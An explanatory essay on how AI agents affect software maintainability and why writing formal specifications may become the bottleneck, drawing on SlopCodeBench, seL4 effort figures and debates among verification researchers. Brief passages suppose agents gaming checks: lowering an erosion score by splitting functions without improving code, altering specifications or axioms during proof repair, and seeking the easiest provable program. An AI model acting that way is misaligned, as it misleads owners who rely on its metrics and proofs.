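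An agent can easily improve its erosion score without improving the program. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with complexity 19, and ten functions of 16 lines with complexity 4 each. The large function has a mass of 190 and the small ones have a combined mass of 160, so erosion is 190/350, or 0.54. Splitting the large function in half can leave two functions with complexity 10 each, which reduces erosion to zero even though the program may be no easier to understand.

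Orlanski and colleagues also told agents to avoid a list of bad habits, such as redundant code and over-engineering:

| Model | Erosion, ordinary prompt | Erosion, with the list | Stages passed, ordinary prompt | Stages passed, with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The code became much better by this measure, but the agents were no more successful at extending it. Three to eight stages may be too few for cleaner code to help, or erosion may leave out much of what makes code hard to change. Newer models have made little difference so far. On a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3 percent of stages at its highest setting with an erosion of 0.56, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 14.3 percent with 0.70.

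These results are compatible with the trial by Borg and colleagues, which covered one supervised change and one further change by a person. If each AI-written change made the next one take 3 percent more effort, a trial of that size would almost certainly fail to detect it, but after 50 changes the effort per change would be more than four times as high. Supervision probably matters too, since a professional who reads the code can reject a bad design before anything depends on it.

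Owners can borrow the design of these experiments. They can pick several changes they may need, have a developer or agent who has never seen the program attempt them, and record the effort required and the number of faults. This gives a direct estimate of maintainability for those changes, but it can't guarantee maintainability for changes nobody thought to try.

### Proofs also need maintenance

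A prover update can break a proof even if the program stays the same. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a case at AdaCore, which develops tools for the SPARK language. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved the correctness of some code for moving data securely in memory. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer verify it. An automatic prover uses rules of thumb to search for proofs, and when its developers change those rules, some proofs become easier to find and others fail.

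Ochem expected the repair to take several days and had put it off for years. He gave an AI agent the code and his original blog post about it, and with a few hints the agent fixed the proofs in about an hour. He then had the agent simplify them, which let him cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120. This is one example from a company that sells the method, and the task suited an agent well because the code already contained the specification and most of the reasoning, and the prover identified each step that failed.

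An owner can avoid such failures by keeping the old prover, but would then miss corrections like those Lean's developers made to its kernel in 2026. After an automatic repair, the owner should confirm that the agent changed only the hints for the prover, not the specification or axioms.

Proofs can also make a program easier to change correctly. If a programmer removes a check that another part of the program relies on, the proof fails near the code that needs it, perhaps years after everyone has forgotten the connection. This helps only if someone can repair the proof after legitimate changes. Nobody will repair a proof of three million lines by hand, so the owner of such a program needs agents to maintain the proof as well as the code.

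### Regenerating the code

If an agent can rewrite a program from its specification and tests, the owner may not need maintainable code at all. Claude translated more than half a million lines of Bun in 11 days, so discarding a large program is no longer absurd. The argument largely holds for a sorting function with a full functional specification. The owner can throw away an unreadable version and have an agent write another and prove it correct, and users should notice at most a difference in speed.

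Most programs don't have such a specification. Bogdan Vasilescu, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, doubts that people can always specify what correct code is, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Orlanski writes in the online introduction to *SlopCodeBench* that nobody can know all the requirements of real software at the start, because they change as people come to understand the problem. Tests are a poor substitute for a specification because, as OpenAI points out, developers often write them to confirm a particular change, not to define what any acceptable program must do.

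A new version can therefore differ from the old one wherever the specification and tests leave a choice open. Suppose they leave open 100 behaviours that users care about, and the new version has a 95 percent chance of matching the old one on each. If these matches are independent, the chance of matching on all 100 is about 0.6 percent. The new version can also bring back an old bug if whoever fixed it didn't add a test or update the specification.

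The program's data and its connections to other software have to remain stable too. A shop's old program may have stored 3 April as "03/04" in millions of records. If the specification only requires the program to store each order's date, a new version could satisfy it for every new order but misread the old records as 4 March. The owner needs a precise description of the stored data or a separately checked conversion, as well as a description of every message that other programs send or expect.

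With enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, including behaviour that nobody promised. If a program happens to list customers of the same age alphabetically, another company's software may start to rely on that order. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. Differential testing against the old version can reveal where a new version behaves differently, but the owner then has to decide which of the old version's oddities to keep.

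SlopCodeBench provides some indirect evidence about regenerating a program from its complete requirements. It excludes problems that leading agents could solve in a single attempt, so starting again would not have worked reliably for the problems that remained. Better agents may change that, but they would still need the missing requirements. A rewritten program would also lose the evidence from years of successful use of the old one, except for properties that someone proves again.

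### What people still need to understand

When agents maintain superhuman code but people can read its specification, those people can learn from the specification that, for example, a payment service must never charge for the same order twice. They also need to know what the specification leaves out, which assumptions the proofs depend on, and why each rule is there. Without those reasons, someone may later delete a rule that looks pointless.

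A specification is also of limited use when the running system fails. If the payment service becomes very slow on a busy day but still gives correct answers, its functional specification doesn't show why. Somebody has to know how to reduce the load or return to an earlier version, and whether that version can read data written by the current one. Borg and colleagues warn of "cognitive debt", which builds up as developers leave more of the thinking to AI assistants. Developers may not notice it until the assistant can't solve a problem.

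People who read only the specification will also find it hard to predict how much work a change will take. In the code-search problem, supporting another language and supporting structural patterns each take only a short description, but supporting structural patterns can require redesigning the whole program. An owner who can't read the code has to rely on an agent's estimate or have an agent attempt the change.

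The usual proxies for maintainability may not help much here, because people designed them for code that people read. He et al. question whether complexity measures suit AI-written code that machines can verify. If only agents will ever edit a program, what matters is how much it costs them to change it correctly, which depends on which agents the owner can use. A program that only one company's model can modify safely becomes much harder to maintain if that company raises its prices or withdraws the model. The owner can check for this dependence in advance by testing that model and another company's on the same trial changes.

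## Whether writing specifications becomes the bottleneck

Even if AI agents can write code, prove it correct and replace it when it becomes hard to change, people still have to say what the code should do. Several researchers expect this step to limit how much trustworthy software anyone can produce. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that once proofs are automatic, the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly. He counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. In February 2026, de Moura called specification "the core engineering discipline" in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Lahiri, writing in March, thinks language models can already write useful specifications and that the difficulty is validating them.

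By the autumn, others in the field were describing the change as having already happened. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions because proofs now take less effort. Both work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people now ask which properties they can prove more than how to prove them.

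### The effort behind seL4

The seL4 microkernel is a good test of the claim because its developers recorded how long each part took. According to *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Gerwin Klein and colleagues, the abstract specification took about 4 person-months. The code took 2.2 person-years, mostly for a Haskell prototype that the developers used to work out the design before writing the C version. The proof took 20 person-years, 11 for seL4 itself and 9 for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.

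Here are the same figures in person-months, first as they were, then with proof a hundred times cheaper, and then with both proof and code a hundred times cheaper:

| | 2009 | Cheap proof | Cheap proof and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4 (2%) | 4 (13%) | 4 (72%) |
| Code | 26.4 (16%) | 26.4 (83%) | 0.3 (5%) |
| Proof | 132 (81%) | 1.3 (4%) | 1.3 (24%) |
| Total | 162.4 | 31.7 | 5.6 |

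If only proof takes less effort, code becomes the largest part of the project, so the claim also depends on code taking less effort. If both take less, the whole project shrinks from about 13.5 person-years to less than six person-months. The specification still takes four person-months, which is now nearly three quarters of the total. Even if code and proof took no effort, those four months would remain, about 1/41 of the effort the project took in 2009.

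The four-month figure for the specification is probably too low, because Klein and colleagues made about 300 changes to it during the proof, many of them to correct mistakes, and counted that work as proof. The time spent on the prototype also included design, or deciding how the microkernel should behave, and faster coding doesn't make those decisions a hundred times quicker. If half of the code effort was design of this kind and stayed at 13.2 months, the total in the last column would be 18.7 months, with 71 percent for design and 21 percent for the specification. Deciding what to build would then take more than three times as long as writing it down formally.

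### Specifications as long as the code

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez doubts that specifications save work at all. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), on her blog Haskell for all, uses the example of Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification, mostly in English, and suggested that people have an agent build the program from it. Much of the document reads like code. It lists the fields of a database, gives a formula for the delay before each retry, and contains whole procedures in code-like notation. The specification is one sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation.

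Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from this document, and the resulting program had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on a task that only required creating an empty code repository. She concludes that a specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program has to become code or something very like it.

Her experiment doesn't show how long the document would have to be. Symphony may have failed because the document left something out or because Claude didn't follow it, and no machine can determine which when the specification is in English. A proof that the program met a formal specification would rule out the second explanation. Gonzalez also cites the YAML format, which has a very detailed specification and a public test suite, yet most programs that read it still don't fully conform. Here the specification already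 exists, so proofs that were easy to produce would help once someone had put it in formal terms.

Her title is partly true. If a machine can evaluate a specification, and the specification allows only one result, it amounts to a very slow program. To sort a list, for example, a computer can try every rearrangement until it finds one in ascending order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so a machine that tried a billion a second could take 77 years. A full functional specification of this kind therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour. But it can be far shorter than a program people would want to use, because most useful programs also have to be fast. The specification for sorting needs only two clauses, however complicated the sorting method is.

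How much shorter a specification is than the program depends on the software. The abstract specification of seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the 8,700 lines of C. For some software, the specification can't be any shorter. If a shop charges a different delivery price for each of 200 countries, with no pattern, both the specification and the program have to list all 200 prices. Long specifications also go wrong in the same way as long programs. Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* gives the example of the formal description of C, which anyone verifying a C compiler needs first.

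Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, argues in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* that a precise specification need not be code. A specification corresponds to a set of possible programs, and code is only one of them. Wayne calls a specification sufficient if its author would be satisfied with any program in the set, even if it leaves many details open. For example, a request for a text box that converts miles to kilometres leaves open whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. A user who wants a rough idea of distances will accept any of them. A runner who enters the length of a marathon, 26.2 miles, may object to a program that multiplies by 1.6, because it gives 41.9 kilometres where the other two give 42.2.

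Wayne adds in a footnote that the program must be a good-faith attempt, which excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. A short specification may be enough for an honest author, but not for an AI agent that searches for the easiest program to prove or for someone who wants to hide a backdoor. Owners who can't assume good faith need longer specifications, which brings them closer to Gonzalez's position.

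Writing a specification is useful partly because it makes people think before they build. Gonzalez's second objection is that companies that adopt specifications to save time are unlikely to allow for that thinking. She suspects that an AI system wrote much of the Symphony document.

### Software that nobody could specify

Most software has never had a complete specification, and Mike Dodds thinks much of it can't have one. *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024) describes his work at Galois, a contract research company, on proofs about parsers, cryptography, communication protocols and other systems. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, he recalls asking clients for a large system's specification and receiving either two presentation slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When his team found that the system didn't match the document, clients said it didn't matter, or that they had changed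 that part six months earlier. When he asked whether a new specification should allow some behaviour, they often hadn't thought about the situation.

Dodds distinguishes software that takes a lot of work to verify from software that nobody knows how to specify. Verifying GCC would take an absurd amount of work, but people know how to do it because they have already verified a smaller C compiler. Nobody can say formally what a web browser is. He thinks specifications work well for systems with a simple mathematical description, a clear boundary, and behaviour that people agree on and rarely change. These include compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels, which he considers a small and unrepresentative group. If proofs become easy to produce, he expects people to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly and then get stuck, because even Claude can't decide for them what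 other software should do.

One of the two New York Times articles on verification companies, reprinted by The Indian Express, says the line between correct and incorrect is harder to draw for an ordinary application such as a social media service than for mathematics. In the other, Metz writes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

Wayne argues in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (2019) that uncertainty about requirements only delays the benefit of formal methods. A team can prove that its program sorts a list and then discover that the customer wanted a different product. People usually conclude that they should build something quickly, see how users react, and leave formal methods aside. But the team can start verifying once it has found out what the customer wants, and it knows some requirements from the beginning,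 such as avoiding crashes and security holes.

Brooker (2026) thinks the delay may be unnecessary. He accepts that specifications are always incomplete, keep changing and often contradict themselves. He argues that after each trial, teams should revise the specification instead of the code and let AI systems produce the new version of the code. His specifications are mostly words and pictures, so they don't support proofs, but the argument extends to formal specifications if agents can repair the proofs each time.

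This speeds up each round of revision only up to a point. Suppose a team needs ten rounds to learn what its customers want, and customers have to use each version for two weeks to find what is wrong with it. If building a version takes four weeks, the project takes 60 weeks. If agents build and prove each version in an hour, it still takes about 20. Faster proofs and specification writing would then hardly shorten the project, because nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting for customers to use the software.

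### Four ways to avoid writing a full specification

De Moura suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification for a fast one. The main benefit is that millions of programmers could review the simple program, while far fewer people can read a formal specification. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write formal proofs about programs, and Wayne has joked that the experts in TLA+, a well-known specification language, would fit in a large school bus. Congdon (2025) quotes both in *The Coming Need for Formal Specification* and worries that reviewing an AI-written specification is pointless for people who don't understand the notation.

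Using a simple, slow program as the specification works less well when even the simple program would be enormous. A browser that ignored speed would still have to handle every kind of web page, so its developers would face the same decisions. A reference program can also be too strict a specification, because the faster program has to copy even details that nobody cares about, such as the order of tied items.

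Precise existing standards can save much of the work of writing a specification. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the written standards for network formats into a specialised language, and a verified compiler turns the result into a parser, a program that reads data in that format. 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 formats. The agents in *The Prover Is the Judge* also started from published standards, including TLS 1.3, which protects most web connections. A research paper can sometimes serve the same purpose. The fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had rebuilt part of the laboratory's reactor-control software in four hours from one paper and a 254-word prompt (Soni, *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*). Soni doesn't say which properties Aristotle proved.

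Even with a standard, someone has to translate it accurately into a formal specification. The encryption standard ML-KEM defines how to decompress its data, but Symbolic Software (2026) found that the formal specification of libcrux defined this step incorrectly. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, the proofs missed two swapped fields. Vaughan (2026) concludes from this that teams should also require tests against known answers and independent programs, especially for security-critical software.

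The PDF format shows that a standard may settle little about how software should behave. PDF has a well-maintained standard, a huge collection of example files and many independent reader programs. But users blame the reader when a file won't open, so each reader tries to repair files that break the rules, in a slightly different way. Most files in the collection that Galois studied were neither clearly valid nor clearly malicious. After several years of work with the PDF Association, Galois had a formal specification that neither matched existing readers nor defined how they should behave. A developer could prove that a new reader followed the official standard exactly, and users would still reject it because it couldn't open their files.

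Some properties apply to so many programs that experts can specify them once. De Moura's example is a database such as SQLite, which should survive a crash in the middle of a write. Let s be the contents of the database, and let t(s) be the contents after a transaction t, a group of changes that belong together. For every s, every t and every moment k at which a crash could happen,

recover(crash(s, t, k)) = s or t(s).

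Under this rule, a crash during a $100 transfer between two accounts can't leave the money missing from both. The rule fits almost any database, but a database that throws away every change also satisfies it, because it always recovers the state before the transaction. A second general rule has to require that changes survive once the database has confirmed them, but neither rule checks whether the $100 went to the right person.

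Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications for Anthropic's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which shows how far this kind of reuse can go. According to RBC-Ukraine, the work was limited to programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one type of processor and running in a simulated version of Linux. Reusable properties are a strong answer to the claim that people can't specify anything until they know their requirements, but a much weaker answer to Dodds, who accepts that memory safety is easy to specify and is concerned with everything else a program does.

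Lahiri suggests specifying only the points where a request is ambiguous. A request with 20 independent ambiguities, each with two possible readings, has 2²⁰ or about a million combined meanings, but a user can pick one of them by answering 20 questions. His system TiCoder asks such questions, and the user can also answer that the result for some input is undefined. Lahiri considers it an open problem to work out which questions would prevent the most bugs in a large program. Rules about a whole module can help, and he describes research in which one well-chosen rule could replace hundreds of specifications of single functions.

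These questions work only if the user knows the answers. A person who asked for a list without duplicates can say at once whether the second 2 should stay. Dodds's clients often couldn't answer his questions, because they had never needed to decide. For such clients, a tool that asked more questions would find more undecided matters without resolving them.

### Specifications written by AI

AI systems can write specifications, though the best model in one test on competition problems wrote a fully correct one only 78 percent of the time. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) automates nearly the whole process with agents that study existing code, decide what is worth specifying, write the specifications and prove theorems in Lean. The agents proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. For raft-rs, a Rust version of the Raft protocol, they proved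 443 theorems with only three nudges from a person.

The number of theorems is a poor measure of how well they protect raft-rs. Computers that use Raft elect a leader by majority vote. Because a majority is more than half of the computers, any two majorities share at least one member, so two leaders can't win the same election if each computer votes only once. An agent can prove this fact about majorities without looking at raft-rs, but the owner learns something about the program from the proof only if the Rust code counts votes in the same way. The number of theorems also depends on how an agent divides its proofs, because ten small steps can count as ten theorems.

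The most valuable theorem about such a program would be that no two computers ever settle on different data for the same position in their records. It would have to be proved for a model that accurately describes the Rust code, and somebody would have to check both the theorem's statement and the model's accuracy. If reading one theorem against the code took ten minutes, checking all 443 would take about 74 hours. Most of that checking is still undone after three nudges, unless the owner picks out the few theorems that matter and reviews those.

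The bugs such systems find are more convincing, because anyone can confirm one by running the real program. In a similar case, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of the company's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who describe the case, call this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

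June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security when AI systems write the specifications, according to Inc. Russia. Proofcraft sells human expertise in verification, so its founders have an interest in saying this, but the risk is real. If the specification repeats the code's mistake, the proof can still succeed, and the owner won't see a failed test that might have prompted a closer look.

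Kleppmann and de Moura both expect AI systems to explain specifications in ordinary language, so that people who can't read the notation can still review them. Kleppmann admits that some subtleties may get lost but considers the risk manageable. For example, the correct specification of the elements that two arrays have in common uses `<==>`, and the faulty one, which also accepts an empty list as the result, differs only in using `==>`. An AI system could easily summarise either as "the result contains the elements that are in both arrays", and a user would approve both. An explanation is safer if the AI system includes examples, for instance by asking whether an empty result is acceptable for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4].

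Owners can also use a prover to check whether two separately written specifications are equivalent, as they can with two programs. If the specifications differ, the prover may be able to find an input that shows how, so the owner can answer a few concrete questions instead of reviewing a long formal text.

### Stating, meaning and wanting

Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified seL4, explains on its page about the project that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want" (Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*). Those are different kinds of work, and each can be the bottleneck for different software:

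| Work that limits progress | Typical software | What AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the statement | Compilers, microkernels, distributed protocols | Much of the writing, with proofs and tests to expose mistakes |
| Judging that the statement says what people meant | Cryptography, payment systems, any program with a long AI-written specification | Examples, explanations and comparisons, but not the final answer |
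| Deciding what people want | Browsers, social media, business software, new products | Faster trial versions, which people still have to use |

Kleppmann and de Moura are mostly right about software like compilers, where people broadly agree on the behaviour and the hard part is describing it. AI systems are quickly getting better at writing those descriptions, so this may not remain a bottleneck for long. Lahiri's point about validation should last longer, because better models can improve the questions put to users, but users still have to answer them. The point applies most where a small mistake can do serious harm, as in cryptography. For a sorting function or a compression library, neither writing nor validating the specification is much of a bottleneck, because the specification is short and people already know what they want.

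One product can run into several of these limits at once. An online shop's encryption library needs a specification that experts have examined closely, but the shop's developers can reuse an existing one. The rule for refunding a customer who returns half of a discounted order may take only a line to formalise, but Dodds's objection still applies to it because the shop's managers haven't agreed on what the rule should be.

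Some of these decisions are about values, as de Moura points out when he asks who decides what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system. Suppose the flow sensor fails in an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. If the pump stops, the patient may go without a drug they need, and if it continues, they may get too much. An AI system could specify either rule in a few lines and prove that the pump follows it. Doctors and regulators would still have to choose the rule, but a formal specification would let them see the choice without having to find it in the code.
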